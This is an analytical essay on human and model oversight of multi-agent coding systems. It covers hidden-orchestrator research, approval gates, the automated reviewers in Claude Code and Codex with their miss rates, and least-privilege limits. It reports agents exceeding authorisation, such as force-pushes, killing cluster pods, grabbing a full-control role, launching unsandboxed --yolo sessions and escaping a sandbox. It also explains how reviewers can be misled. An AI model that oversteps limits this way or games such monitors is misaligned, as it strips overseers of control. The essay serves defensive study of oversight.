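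The four agents spent four days looking for the list, more than eight hours each, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it did not exist. A person eventually stepped in to end the search. The case shows how an error can become harder to correct once it is written to a file, but it cannot show what a bad orchestrator does, because the agents were peers with no orchestrator above them. It also weakens the common proposal to prevent such errors by mixing models from different companies, because the Village had already done that.

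An orchestrator can also fail by choosing the wrong sub-agent. Mao, Qian and colleagues (*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, 2026) found in benchmark tests that the identity a sub-agent displays can change the role and authority an orchestrator gives it.

### Orchestrators that the other agents cannot see

In all these cases the agents know who is giving the orders, or could find out. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) studied what happens when agents do not know this. The study ran 365 simulations using Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with five agents that had names and personalities.

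Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and others had a hidden orchestrator, which edited and redistributed messages that the rest of the team saw as automatic policy updates. Fukui also varied the ethical instructions, giving some teams a long set of principles and others none. In about half of the runs, the agents shared a house where an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. In the other half, they reviewed a software specification. Most of these specifications contained three planted errors, and the rest had none.

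The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write privately. For the shared-house runs, Fukui calculated a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private writing and with words about protection, and falls with sexual words. The name comes from psychiatry, but the index only counts words and actions, and Fukui warns against reading it as a clinical measure.

With the long ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored higher than teams with a visible leader. The averages were about one standard deviation apart (effect size 0.975, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Fukui specified this comparison before analysing the data, but registered the plan after some of the data had been collected.

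The largest effect, which was not part of the plan, was that hidden orchestrators put 44% of their actions into private writing, against 11% for the workers on the same teams (an effect size of 3.56). Fukui interprets this as the orchestrator withdrawing into itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the hidden orchestrator's instructions included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members", which gives a model an obvious reason to say less in public.

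That also complicates the planned result, because the index covers the whole team, including the orchestrator. On Fukui's averages, with each agent weighted equally, the orchestrator alone accounts for about half of the difference in private writing between hidden-orchestrator and visible-leader teams. The workers account for the other half, so their behavior differed too. They also wrote privately more often than members of leaderless teams, with a moderate effect size of 0.50, even though a keyword search found no sign that any of them had noticed the orchestrator.

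None of this affected the code review, in which every team that received the flawed specification found at least one planted error, however Fukui had organised the team. He concludes that tests of output alone would miss the changes he measured. But the perfect score is less informative than it looks, because he scored the reviews by keyword, and all 60 reviews of clean specifications also produced keyword hits. The discussion in the house and the code review were also very different tasks, so a team that behaved oddly under threats in the fictional house might have behaved normally while reviewing code.

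Fukui also tried a weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, in three pilot rounds of the code review. The share of runs that found any planted error fell from 89% to 62% and then to 11%. The rounds included only 26 runs in total, too few to show whether a hidden orchestrator contributed to the drop.

The results are a reason to test hidden orchestration in real products, and Fukui calls for replication with other models and tasks. He suggests that Claude Code and similar tools share features with his hidden condition because they also split up a request behind the scenes. The resemblance is loose, since a Claude Code sub-agent gets its task from the orchestrator at the start and reports back to it, whereas Fukui's workers were on what appeared to be a team of equals while one member secretly rewrote the messages.

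## The case for asking a person before launches and risky actions

The simplest way to keep a person in charge of agents is to make the agents ask before they launch other agents or take an action that could do harm. People who favour this point out that an agent cannot look up the correct meaning of "clean up old branches", because what counts as old depends on what the developer wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper on handing tasks to agents, treats this dependence on preference as a property of the task. When success is a matter of preference, a person typically has to specify what they value and give feedback along the way, whereas a strict pass-or-fail contract can be enough when the criteria are objective.

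"Delete every branch whose commits are all in the main code" is nearly objective, so an agent could carry it out alone. "Clean up old branches" depends on what the developer wants. A better model would guess that correctly more often, but the developer may be the only one who knows the fact that matters for `payments-rewrite`, that its author is on leave and coming back.

Someone also has to answer for a deletion. If the author returns to find four months of work gone, she can ask the developer why, and the developer can explain, apologise or lose access to the server. A model can't be held to account in these ways. But holding a person to account means little if they had no say at the time. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* therefore asks whether the person behind a delegation can still authorise, redirect or revoke an action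 at the moment an agent carries it out. A developer who first learns of the deletion from a summary could not have done any of these.

Launching an agent does no harm by itself, so asking a person first needs a separate argument from the one for risky actions. Curry's *Spawn-Time Consent Gate*, part of a catalogue of interface designs for agents, treats a launch as a new grant of authority. Someone who agrees to run an orchestrator has not agreed to every agent it may later create, and Curry calls it "silent trust transfer" when the first approval is taken to cover them. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* gives the example of a finance assistant that has access to a database of customer transactions and asks a second agent to summarise some of the accounts. The second agent then works on customer records, although no policy gave it access to them. Curry's gate would ask a person to approve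 that delegation first. The catalogue lists the gate's interface as "coming soon", so for now it is more a principle than a working design.

### Four points at which to ask

A harness can prompt a person to review the plan, the launch, a single action or the finished result. The person needs different information at each stage, partly because some of the facts do not exist at the earlier ones.

| Approval point | Task text and its author | Permissions and reach | Reversibility |
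|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The user's request next to the orchestrator's version, with its additions marked | The agents it expects to start, their tools and the systems they can change | Any steps that nobody can undo |
| Launch | The full message to the sub-agent, and whether a person or a model wrote it | What the sub-agent gets from its parent, and whether it may launch others | The worst action those permissions allow |
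| Single action | The exact command, the sub-agent that issued it and the instruction behind it | The particular item that the command changes | Whether a copy exists, and for how long |
| Finished result | The user's request next to a list of what the agents did | Everything that changed, including anything outside the task | What the person can still restore |

In the branch clean-up, the developer would see one plan, showing the ninety-day definition and the shared server. The orchestrator added both, and the developer could correct either in a few seconds. But the plan names no branches, so the developer would not catch `payments-rewrite` by reading it.

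Asking the developer to approve each launch would produce twelve nearly identical questions. The developer could notice from the instructions that the `hotfix/` limit is missing, but only by reading them closely. Permissions are easier to check. The developer should notice if a sub-agent meant for the billing repository can also write to the other eleven, and can do so before the sub-agent has done anything.

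The developer could also be asked one question instead of twelve. Codex has an experimental tool that reads a table, starts one sub-agent per row and fills the row's values into a shared instruction template. In OpenAI's example, the user writes the template as part of the request. If the table listed the twelve repositories, the developer would know exactly what each sub-agent was told, because only the repository's name would differ.

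Asking before each action means 60 questions, and this is the only stage at which a prompt names the `payments-rewrite` branch. The developer has good reason to refuse if the prompt also gives the branch's author and the amount of unmerged work, but a prompt that gives only the command looks like all the others. Some products let people choose which actions an agent must ask about. For instance, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that can be made to ask before editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event.

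An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. Lecture slides from the computer science department at UT Austin suggest that the agent first prepare the exact action and the person approve a digest of it, a short code computed from its contents. The program then checks that nothing has changed before it proceeds. If the digest covered the branch's latest commit and a colleague pushed new work after the developer approved the deletion, the check would fail and the branch would not be deleted.

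Reviewing the finished result takes only one question, but by then all 60 branches are gone. A final review suits work that the developer can throw away, such as an unmerged code change. After a deletion, the review helps only if someone can still recover the commits.

### How a sub-agent's question reaches a person in Codex

When a Codex sub-agent's labelled prompt appears, the user can press `o` to open its thread and see what the sub-agent has been doing before approving, rejecting or answering the request. *Display pending child-thread approvals in TUI*, a change to Codex's code from around February 2026, removed an override that had set sub-agents' approval policy to "Never". It also added a list of waiting approvals above the box where the user types.

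A sub-agent's label may not help much on its own. OpenAI lets users give sub-agents nicknames, such as Atlas, Delta and Echo, to tell apart copies of the same agent. If a request shows only that Delta is trying to delete a branch, the person reading it can't tell which repository would be affected.

Opening the thread should settle that, but the user may still be unable to read what the orchestrator told the sub-agent. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* that a change merged on 5 June 2026 encrypts the parent's message in Codex's newer delegation system. OpenAI's servers decrypt the message, and the user's machine stores no plain-text copy. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a person to consent to the launch, since the task text is the first thing that person would need to see.

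Nobody can answer approval requests during a scheduled overnight run, so Codex refuses any action that needs a new approval. This would work well for the branch clean-up. The 300 read-only tool calls would go ahead, the 60 deletions would fail, and in the morning the developer could find a list of branches to consider deleting. After the refusal, though, the model might report the problem or look for another way to delete the branches.

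None of these prompts appear if the user starts the session with `--yolo`, a setting that sub-agents inherit. ChatGPT Work runs sub-agents on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says the product has no approval-mode setting, although permissions for particular websites and connected services still apply. Its web sidebar shows what the sub-agents are doing but has no control for stopping or redirecting an individual sub-agent.

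### Sorting actions by risk

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that reviewers who are asked about every action start to approve by reflex. It recommends pausing an agent only where a person's judgment could change the outcome. As a baseline, it lets agents read data without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

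A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone. It takes medium-risk actions while keeping an operator informed, and it waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible.

In the branch clean-up, AWS's baseline would send all 60 deletions to a person because they delete data. Sorting actions by reversibility could instead let the agents delete, without asking, any branch whose commits are all in the main code, since no work would be lost. If 52 of the 60 branches were fully merged, the developer would only have to review the other eight.

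AWS insists that fixed rules sort actions by risk. A model that has read the same files and web pages as the agent could be misled by the same planted text and mark a dangerous action as harmless. A model may suggest a rating, but the rules have to check it. Checking whether a branch contains unmerged commits is an easy case, because an ordinary program can do it.

Reviewers also need enough context to decide. AWS recommends showing them the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences in the same place where they approve or refuse the action. A person may give standing approval for routine operations, but only for a specific command, input pattern or resource, and someone must be able to revoke it. This would rule out a bored developer allowing the delete command for the rest of the session, because that approval would cover every future deletion.

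Every request should have a deadline. If no one has answered by then, the system can ask a second reviewer or a manager, or apply a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking does almost no harm in the case of old branches, which can wait until Monday. It is less obviously safe when delay does harm, for example if an agent is trying to disconnect a server that is under attack. Waiting can also fail for a technical reason. On AWS's own agent service, a session that freezes while it waits for a reviewer stops answering health checks, and the service ends it after 15 minutes.

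AWS presents all of this as good practice and gives no figures on how much better reviewers do under such a system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe responsibility for this bias as split asymmetrically between a system's providers and the organisations that use it.

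According to the National Law Review's summary, the high-risk class includes stand-alone systems in certain fields, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also includes AI built into some products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The same orchestrator would probably qualify if used to rank job applicants, but not normally if used to delete old code branches.

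None of these systems has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the starting date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. For most systems put on the market before the date that applies to them, the rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

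Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", not a person's approval of each step. A person who watches a system and can stop it may satisfy this without approving anything beforehand. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers this disproportionate. Legislators could have required prior approval for every high-risk system in the same article, but they did not.

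One can still reasonably argue that some actions need approval in advance. Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output, and nobody can reverse a deletion if no copy exists. Asking first may be the only way to give the overseer any real power over such an action. But this is an interpretation, and it would cover only the irreversible steps in a run, at most 60 of the 360 tool calls in the branch clean-up.

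The article does not mention agents that launch other agents, but its requirement that people can halt the system seems relevant to them, because stopping an orchestrator would hardly halt the system if its sub-agents kept running.

### Delay, overload and larger questions

OpenAI objects that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask whether it may fetch a web page. The half-hour of prompts in the branch clean-up supports this objection. Anthropic's agent view makes the waiting easier to manage by showing in one list which Claude Code sessions are blocked on the user's input, but the user still has to answer them all.

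In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp regards blocking delegation as a common design mistake. This objection to launch gates deserves to be taken seriously partly because a strict gate on the launch tool could lead agents to start sessions from the shell, out of overseers' sight. UT Austin's slides describe a similar gap for actions, in which a program that contacts an outside service directly makes no tool call, so no permission rule applies to it.

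Defenders of approval reply that agents should ask less often, about larger decisions. Curry requires no new prompt for a sub-agent that the person saw and accepted before the run. The developer would approve the twelve sub-agents together and be asked about launches again only if something tried to start a thirteenth.

But larger questions tend to be vaguer, as "remove stale branches" was. The reply works much better if the clean-up is split into two stages, first listing the branches and then deleting them. The developer can then make one decision about 60 named branches, or about eight if a rule allows fully merged branches to be deleted without asking. Even at two minutes each, reviewing eight branches takes 16 minutes, and the list includes `payments-rewrite` with its author's name beside it.

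Some agents cannot list their commands beforehand. An agent repairing a live server, for example, has to choose each command based on the result of the last one. The person in charge must then either answer many prompts or give the agent broad permission to act.

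## The case for letting a second model approve

Many people faced with that choice pick broad permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all of them. Users do read some requests, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they approve single commands with little scrutiny.

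Anthropic and OpenAI think a second model should answer most of these prompts. An automated reviewer can check the 360th command as carefully as the first, at any hour, and people then deal only with the exceptions. Vorwerck reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, was building his own version before Anthropic released one. Zhou's sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and forwarded anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

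Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a paper describing OpenAI's own reviewer, that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval rule as one more obstacle. They would therefore leave approval to a separate model call whose only job is to decide whether an action should run.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

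In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews Claude's actions instead of the user. It does not review all of them. As Anthropic explains, the harness first sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed. These run at once.
- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later.
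- **Tier 3** is everything else, including shell commands that change something, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of sub-agents. These go to the reviewer.

A careless rule in tier 1 could let almost anything through. If a user has allowed every Python command, a Python script can delete files or contact a server. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also ignores rules that allow launches in advance, so every launch needs the reviewer's approval. In the branch clean-up, most of the 300 read-only calls would run unreviewed, and the reviewer would review 12 launches and 60 deletions.

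The reviewer checks each of these actions in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass, and the agent carries on. If the first stage flags an action, the reviewer examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The second stage takes fairly little computation because only the final instruction changes and the computer can reuse most of its earlier work.

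At both stages, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision by writing something like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier." Even an honest agent could do this, because if it has misread a request, it will probably explain its misreading sincerely and well.

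The harness also removes the results of tool calls, since an attacker would plant instructions in files and web pages. A separate scan checks those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

Anthropic also tried changing what the reviewer read. When the reviewer also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

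The chosen design can leave the reviewer without important information in the branch clean-up. A sub-agent may have found that `payments-rewrite` contains four months of unmerged work, but the reviewer sees only a command to delete a branch of that name. It can judge whether the developer authorised deletions at all, but has little chance of telling this branch from the 59 others. Claude Code does show the reviewer whether a repository has uncommitted changes before a command that would discard them, but that check covers the developer's own copy and would not help with a branch on the shared server.

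The reviewer judges what the user has authorised from the request and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Under these rules, "clean up my branches" does not permit a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is only a question. The default rules list actions to block, such as force-pushes, production deployments and, currently, launching an agent that runs without human approval or a sandbox. OpenAI's model did roughly the last of these when it started a second Codex session with `--yolo`.

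### The checks at launch and return

The reviewer checks an orchestrator's instruction at launch, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user said, because the instruction looks like the user's own once it is inside the sub-agent's session.

In the branch clean-up, the orchestrator tries to launch the first sub-agent with the message "delete all stale remote branches in this repository". The developer did not ask to delete anything or change the shared server, so the reviewer should refuse the launch, before any sub-agent has touched the repository.

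The orchestrator gets the refusal as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It could then launch a sub-agent only to list the candidate branches. The reviewer has no obvious reason to refuse that, and the developer would then have a list to approve.

This check might also catch the missing `hotfix/` limit. The reviewer treats any limit the user states in conversation as a reason to block, and at launch it can read the developer's remark that those branches must stay. Inside the sub-agent's session, the reviewer can't see that limit unless it is also in the project's instruction file. Even in the main session, the remark can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

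If the launch check misses the problem, the reviewer still examines each deletion as the sub-agent attempts it. That review is weaker because the order to delete now looks like it came from the user. But the order names no branches, and the default rules block deleting a resource that Claude did not create in the session unless the user named it, so the reviewer may still catch the problem. Anthropic's published error rates do not separate launches from other actions, so it is hard to say how much each check contributes.

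The check at return addresses a different danger, that a sub-agent accepts a harmless task and then follows an instruction planted in something it reads. Before the orchestrator sees the sub-agent's final report, the reviewer reads the sub-agent's whole history of actions and, in the current version, the report itself. If the reviewer finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, with a security warning above it.

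Suppose the orchestrator told the billing sub-agent only to list old branches, but a file in the repository contained a planted instruction to delete them, and five deletions got past the reviewer. When the sub-agent reported back, the reviewer could notice that it had deleted branches it was asked only to list, and warn the orchestrator. The warning would not restore the branches, but it could keep the orchestrator from relying on the report or passing the planted instruction to the other eleven sub-agents. Discarding the report would not restore the branches either, and the orchestrator would lose its account of what had happened.

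The warning goes to the orchestrator, however. Whether the developer hears about it depends on what the orchestrator puts in its summary.

### After three refusals, or twenty

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent normally tries something else. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. Users cannot change either limit.

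The developer might reach the first limit within seconds. If the orchestrator tried to launch all twelve sub-agents with the same message and the reviewer refused each one, the third refusal would bring up a prompt, assuming Claude Code counts simultaneous launches separately. The developer would then see the orchestrator's version of the request while all the branches still existed. That is roughly what people who favour approval before launches want, although the developer could still click yes.

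A headless run has no screen on which to show the approval prompt. Anthropic originally ended the process when such a run reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the action does not run but Claude keeps working. This is more useful for an overnight clean-up, because reaching the limit in one repository no longer ends the work on the other eleven. But Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user would not want, and a headless run without a separate channel for approvals no longer has that backstop.

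### What the reviewer blocks and misses

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, used to measure how often the reviewer blocks harmless work. The second was 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and which an employee had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company. The counts below are the published rates multiplied by the size of each set.

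| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5%, or 850 | 0.4%, or 40 |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) | 6.6%, or 3 to 4 | 17%, or about 9 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through (false negatives) | 1.8%, or 18 | 5.7%, or 57 |

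The second stage prevents about 810 needless refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic could have caught more of those by using only the first stage, but it would have needlessly refused about one in every twelve of the agent's actions, and people would probably have switched the reviewer off.

The 17% miss rate deserves the most attention because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It is also the least certain figure, because nine misses in 52 give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

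Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most refusals could be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At the published rates, the reviewer would stop about eight of them, miss about two, and block 40 harmless ones. Five out of six refusals would be wrong. This is one reason to let the agent try another way instead of asking a person about each refusal, since a person who got mostly false alarms would soon start approving those by reflex too.

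Most of the misses Anthropic examined were of the kind already described, in which the reviewer treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push. A request to "clean up old branches" can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

Under the current rules, a user's approval has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch that would be overwritten. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. These rules describe the right behaviour, but a model still has to apply them. Anthropic's later tests used other sets of actions, so they can't show whether the 17% has fallen.

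In one of those later tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total is slightly too favorable because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked from, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the miss rate on real work.

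Anthropic also describes a few cases from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The reviewer stopped both. These cases show that the reviewer can prevent serious mistakes, but Anthropic selected them itself, so they don't show how often it does.

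### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, and it relies much more on the sandbox. Codex can do anything the sandbox allows without review. When it asks to go beyond the sandbox, a separate Codex agent, rather than a person, reviews the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the usual triggers for review, including blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website.

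Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The Codex reviewer also reads more than Claude Code's. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but rarely does. In the branch clean-up, it might therefore learn that `payments-rewrite` contains unmerged work, which Claude Code's reviewer probably would not. But it also reads text that an attacker could have written and explanations that could mislead it. OpenAI and Anthropic made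 opposite choices about how much the reviewer sees, and their results don't show which is better because they used different models and tests.

Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, so each of the 60 deletions on the shared server would need a review. The launches might not need one, because OpenAI's list of review triggers, as of May 2026, does not include starting a sub-agent, and OpenAI describes no equivalent of Anthropic's two handoff checks. In that case, the first meaningful review would come when a sub-agent tried to delete something.

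After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by other means. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can open a list of recent refusals and approve one exact action for one retry, but that approval does not cover any other action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which is given the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

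The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, which included irreversible operations and unintended data transfers. It also refused 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data, but that figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still the relevant one for anyone worried about deleted branches. None of these figures are comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real actions.

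Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison of its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer, so Auto-review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic's latest models did almost as well without a reviewer, as an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded. The test therefore shows a good deal about the Claude models but very little about what auto mode adds to them. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

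OpenAI does not present the reviewer as a guarantee. The reviewer judges single requests at the edge of the sandbox, so a model deliberately hiding its aims could make requests that look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues say that guarding against such a model calls for other methods, such as monitoring the agent's reasoning.

They also found a user at OpenAI with the kind of habit they want to replace. The user had set the command `codex exec --yolo` to "always allow", so any agent in that user's sessions could start another one with no approval prompts and no sandbox.

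### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. By 10 July all users could choose it, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. As of September, Enterprise customers and users who pay through the API still started in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

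That exception did not last long. According to Anthropic's change log, auto mode became the default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers on 25 September, and on every plan and provider on 28 September. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow within a week. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch.

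From 29 September, some headless runs also started in auto mode if nobody had chosen a setting. A later version returned them to Manual, where any call that needs approval fails unless the user has arranged for something to approve it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* confirmed on 12 November that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, while headless runs and organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law start in Manual.

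In November, Claude Code changed in two ways how it handles calls that get no answer from the reviewer. Anthropic's servers now do the reviewing in many sessions. Since 6 November, if the servers can't check a call in certain setups, including some that route requests through a company's own gateway, Claude Code asks the user or refuses the call. Previously, it used its built-in reviewer instead. Claude Code also now tells the user when a sub-agent's action has received no verdict, which the main view didn't show before.

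The companies in Vorwerck's article still keep some decisions for people. Zhou uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, verifies each call by hand when a session can change production systems. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are not a random sample. They do agree with Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes to production systems.

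Company rules may lag behind the software. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that most governance documents still name a human as the approver. A company with such a document may have stopped following it when the default changed, without anyone deciding to.

### Could both models make the same mistake?

Two models from one company might overlook the same fault, as two people trained at the same school may. In Claude Code, the working model and its reviewer are both Claude. When Claude Code runs its own reviewer, it normally uses Claude Sonnet 5, so anyone who works with Sonnet 5 has a model checking itself. If that reviewer is unavailable, Claude Code can use the session's own model instead. Users can now choose the reviewer, but the example Anthropic gives is an older Claude model.

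The size of the problem depends on whether the two models' errors are correlated. Suppose an agent oversteps once in 1,000 actions. If the reviewer misses 5.7% of dangerous actions whatever their cause, as it did with the synthetic leaks, about one overstep gets through every 17,500 actions. If it instead misses 17% of this agent's oversteps, about one gets through every 5,900 actions, three times as often.

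Anthropic's 17% already includes some of this effect, because the 52 actions were ones that Claude had attempted. In the force-push case, one Claude model took "clean up the PR" as permission, and then another did the same. But the gap between 17% and 5.7% could also exist because an attempt to send secrets to an outside server is easier to recognise than a request interpreted a little too broadly. The 52 cases also include only mistakes that somebody noticed. If Claude tends to make an error that people also tend to overlook, that error would be missing from the set, and the true miss rate would be higher.

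A review can be useful even when the same model acts as both agent and reviewer. The reviewer has a different task, is not trying to finish the job and cannot see the agent's reasons. If the agent overstepped because it was trying hard to finish, the same model may well see the problem when asked only whether the user allowed the action. This argument is weaker when the agent misread the request, because both models have to interpret the same vague sentence.

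A reviewer model from another company might interpret it differently. That seems worth testing, but the available evidence does not show how much it would help. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so using a weaker outside model could avoid some errors the two models would share but introduce new ones.

A different model also would not know that the author of `payments-rewrite` is on leave and coming back. If nothing it reads mentions this, the reviewer needs another reason to refuse the deletion, such as that the developer never named the branch.

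## The case for fixing limits before any agent starts

People who favour fixing limits first decide before the run what agents can reach, so that a misread request or a planted instruction can do little harm. If the developer had given the orchestrator a login that could read the shared server but not change it, all 60 deletions would have failed, whatever the orchestrator wrote in its instructions and however anyone understood "old". No sub-agent could have deleted `payments-rewrite`, so nobody would have had to judge that deletion.

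A login without write access blocks the sixtieth attempted deletion as reliably as the first. A person gets tired, and Anthropic's reviewer missed about one in six of the overreaching actions in its test. The login also restricts sub-agents that nobody expected. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe an experimental harness from Amazon that takes this approach. They assume that an attacker has already taken over the model and that it follows any instruction in the attacker's text. The model's permissions then determine how much damage it can do, and someone can work that out before anything runs.

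### Supervising agents like employees

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) that companies already know how to set such limits because they set them for their staff. He was responding to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that competition might push companies to cut back on checking AI decisions. Lee had tried approving each of Claude Code's commands himself, but he often didn't understand them and soon gave it blanket permission for many common ones. He felt fairly safe doing so because Claude Code could only reach files in the folder where it was working.

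In security engineering, the principle of least privilege means giving a new employee a key to one office and a login for only the files the job requires. Lee thinks the principle suits agents better than people, because an employee does many jobs in a week and tight restrictions get in the way. A company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox that contains only what the task needs, and delete the copy if the result is bad. Good results go through the same checks as a programmer's work, such as automated tests, review by an experienced developer and a gradual release.

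This works well when the result is a proposed code change, which does nothing until someone accepts it. It works less well for the branch clean-up, because the job is to change the shared server, and the developer can't review the result until the branches are gone. The argument also depends on the sandbox containing the agents, and in 2026 OpenAI had to pause access to a model that had got around its sandbox.

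An agent can launch twelve others in a few seconds and give each one its own access, which an employee usually can't do with assistants. Companies that let managers hire people don't let those managers grant access they lack themselves, and agent harnesses need a similar rule.

### What a sub-agent inherits

The simplest rule is to give sub-agents their parent's limits, as Codex does. This keeps the sub-agents of a read-only session read-only, but it also passes on loose settings. OpenAI lets users mark a code reviewer as read-only in its definition file, but if the user then starts the main session with `--yolo`, the reviewer can change files without asking. In later documentation, OpenAI tells users of its code-editor extension to choose the parent's permission mode before they ask Codex to delegate.

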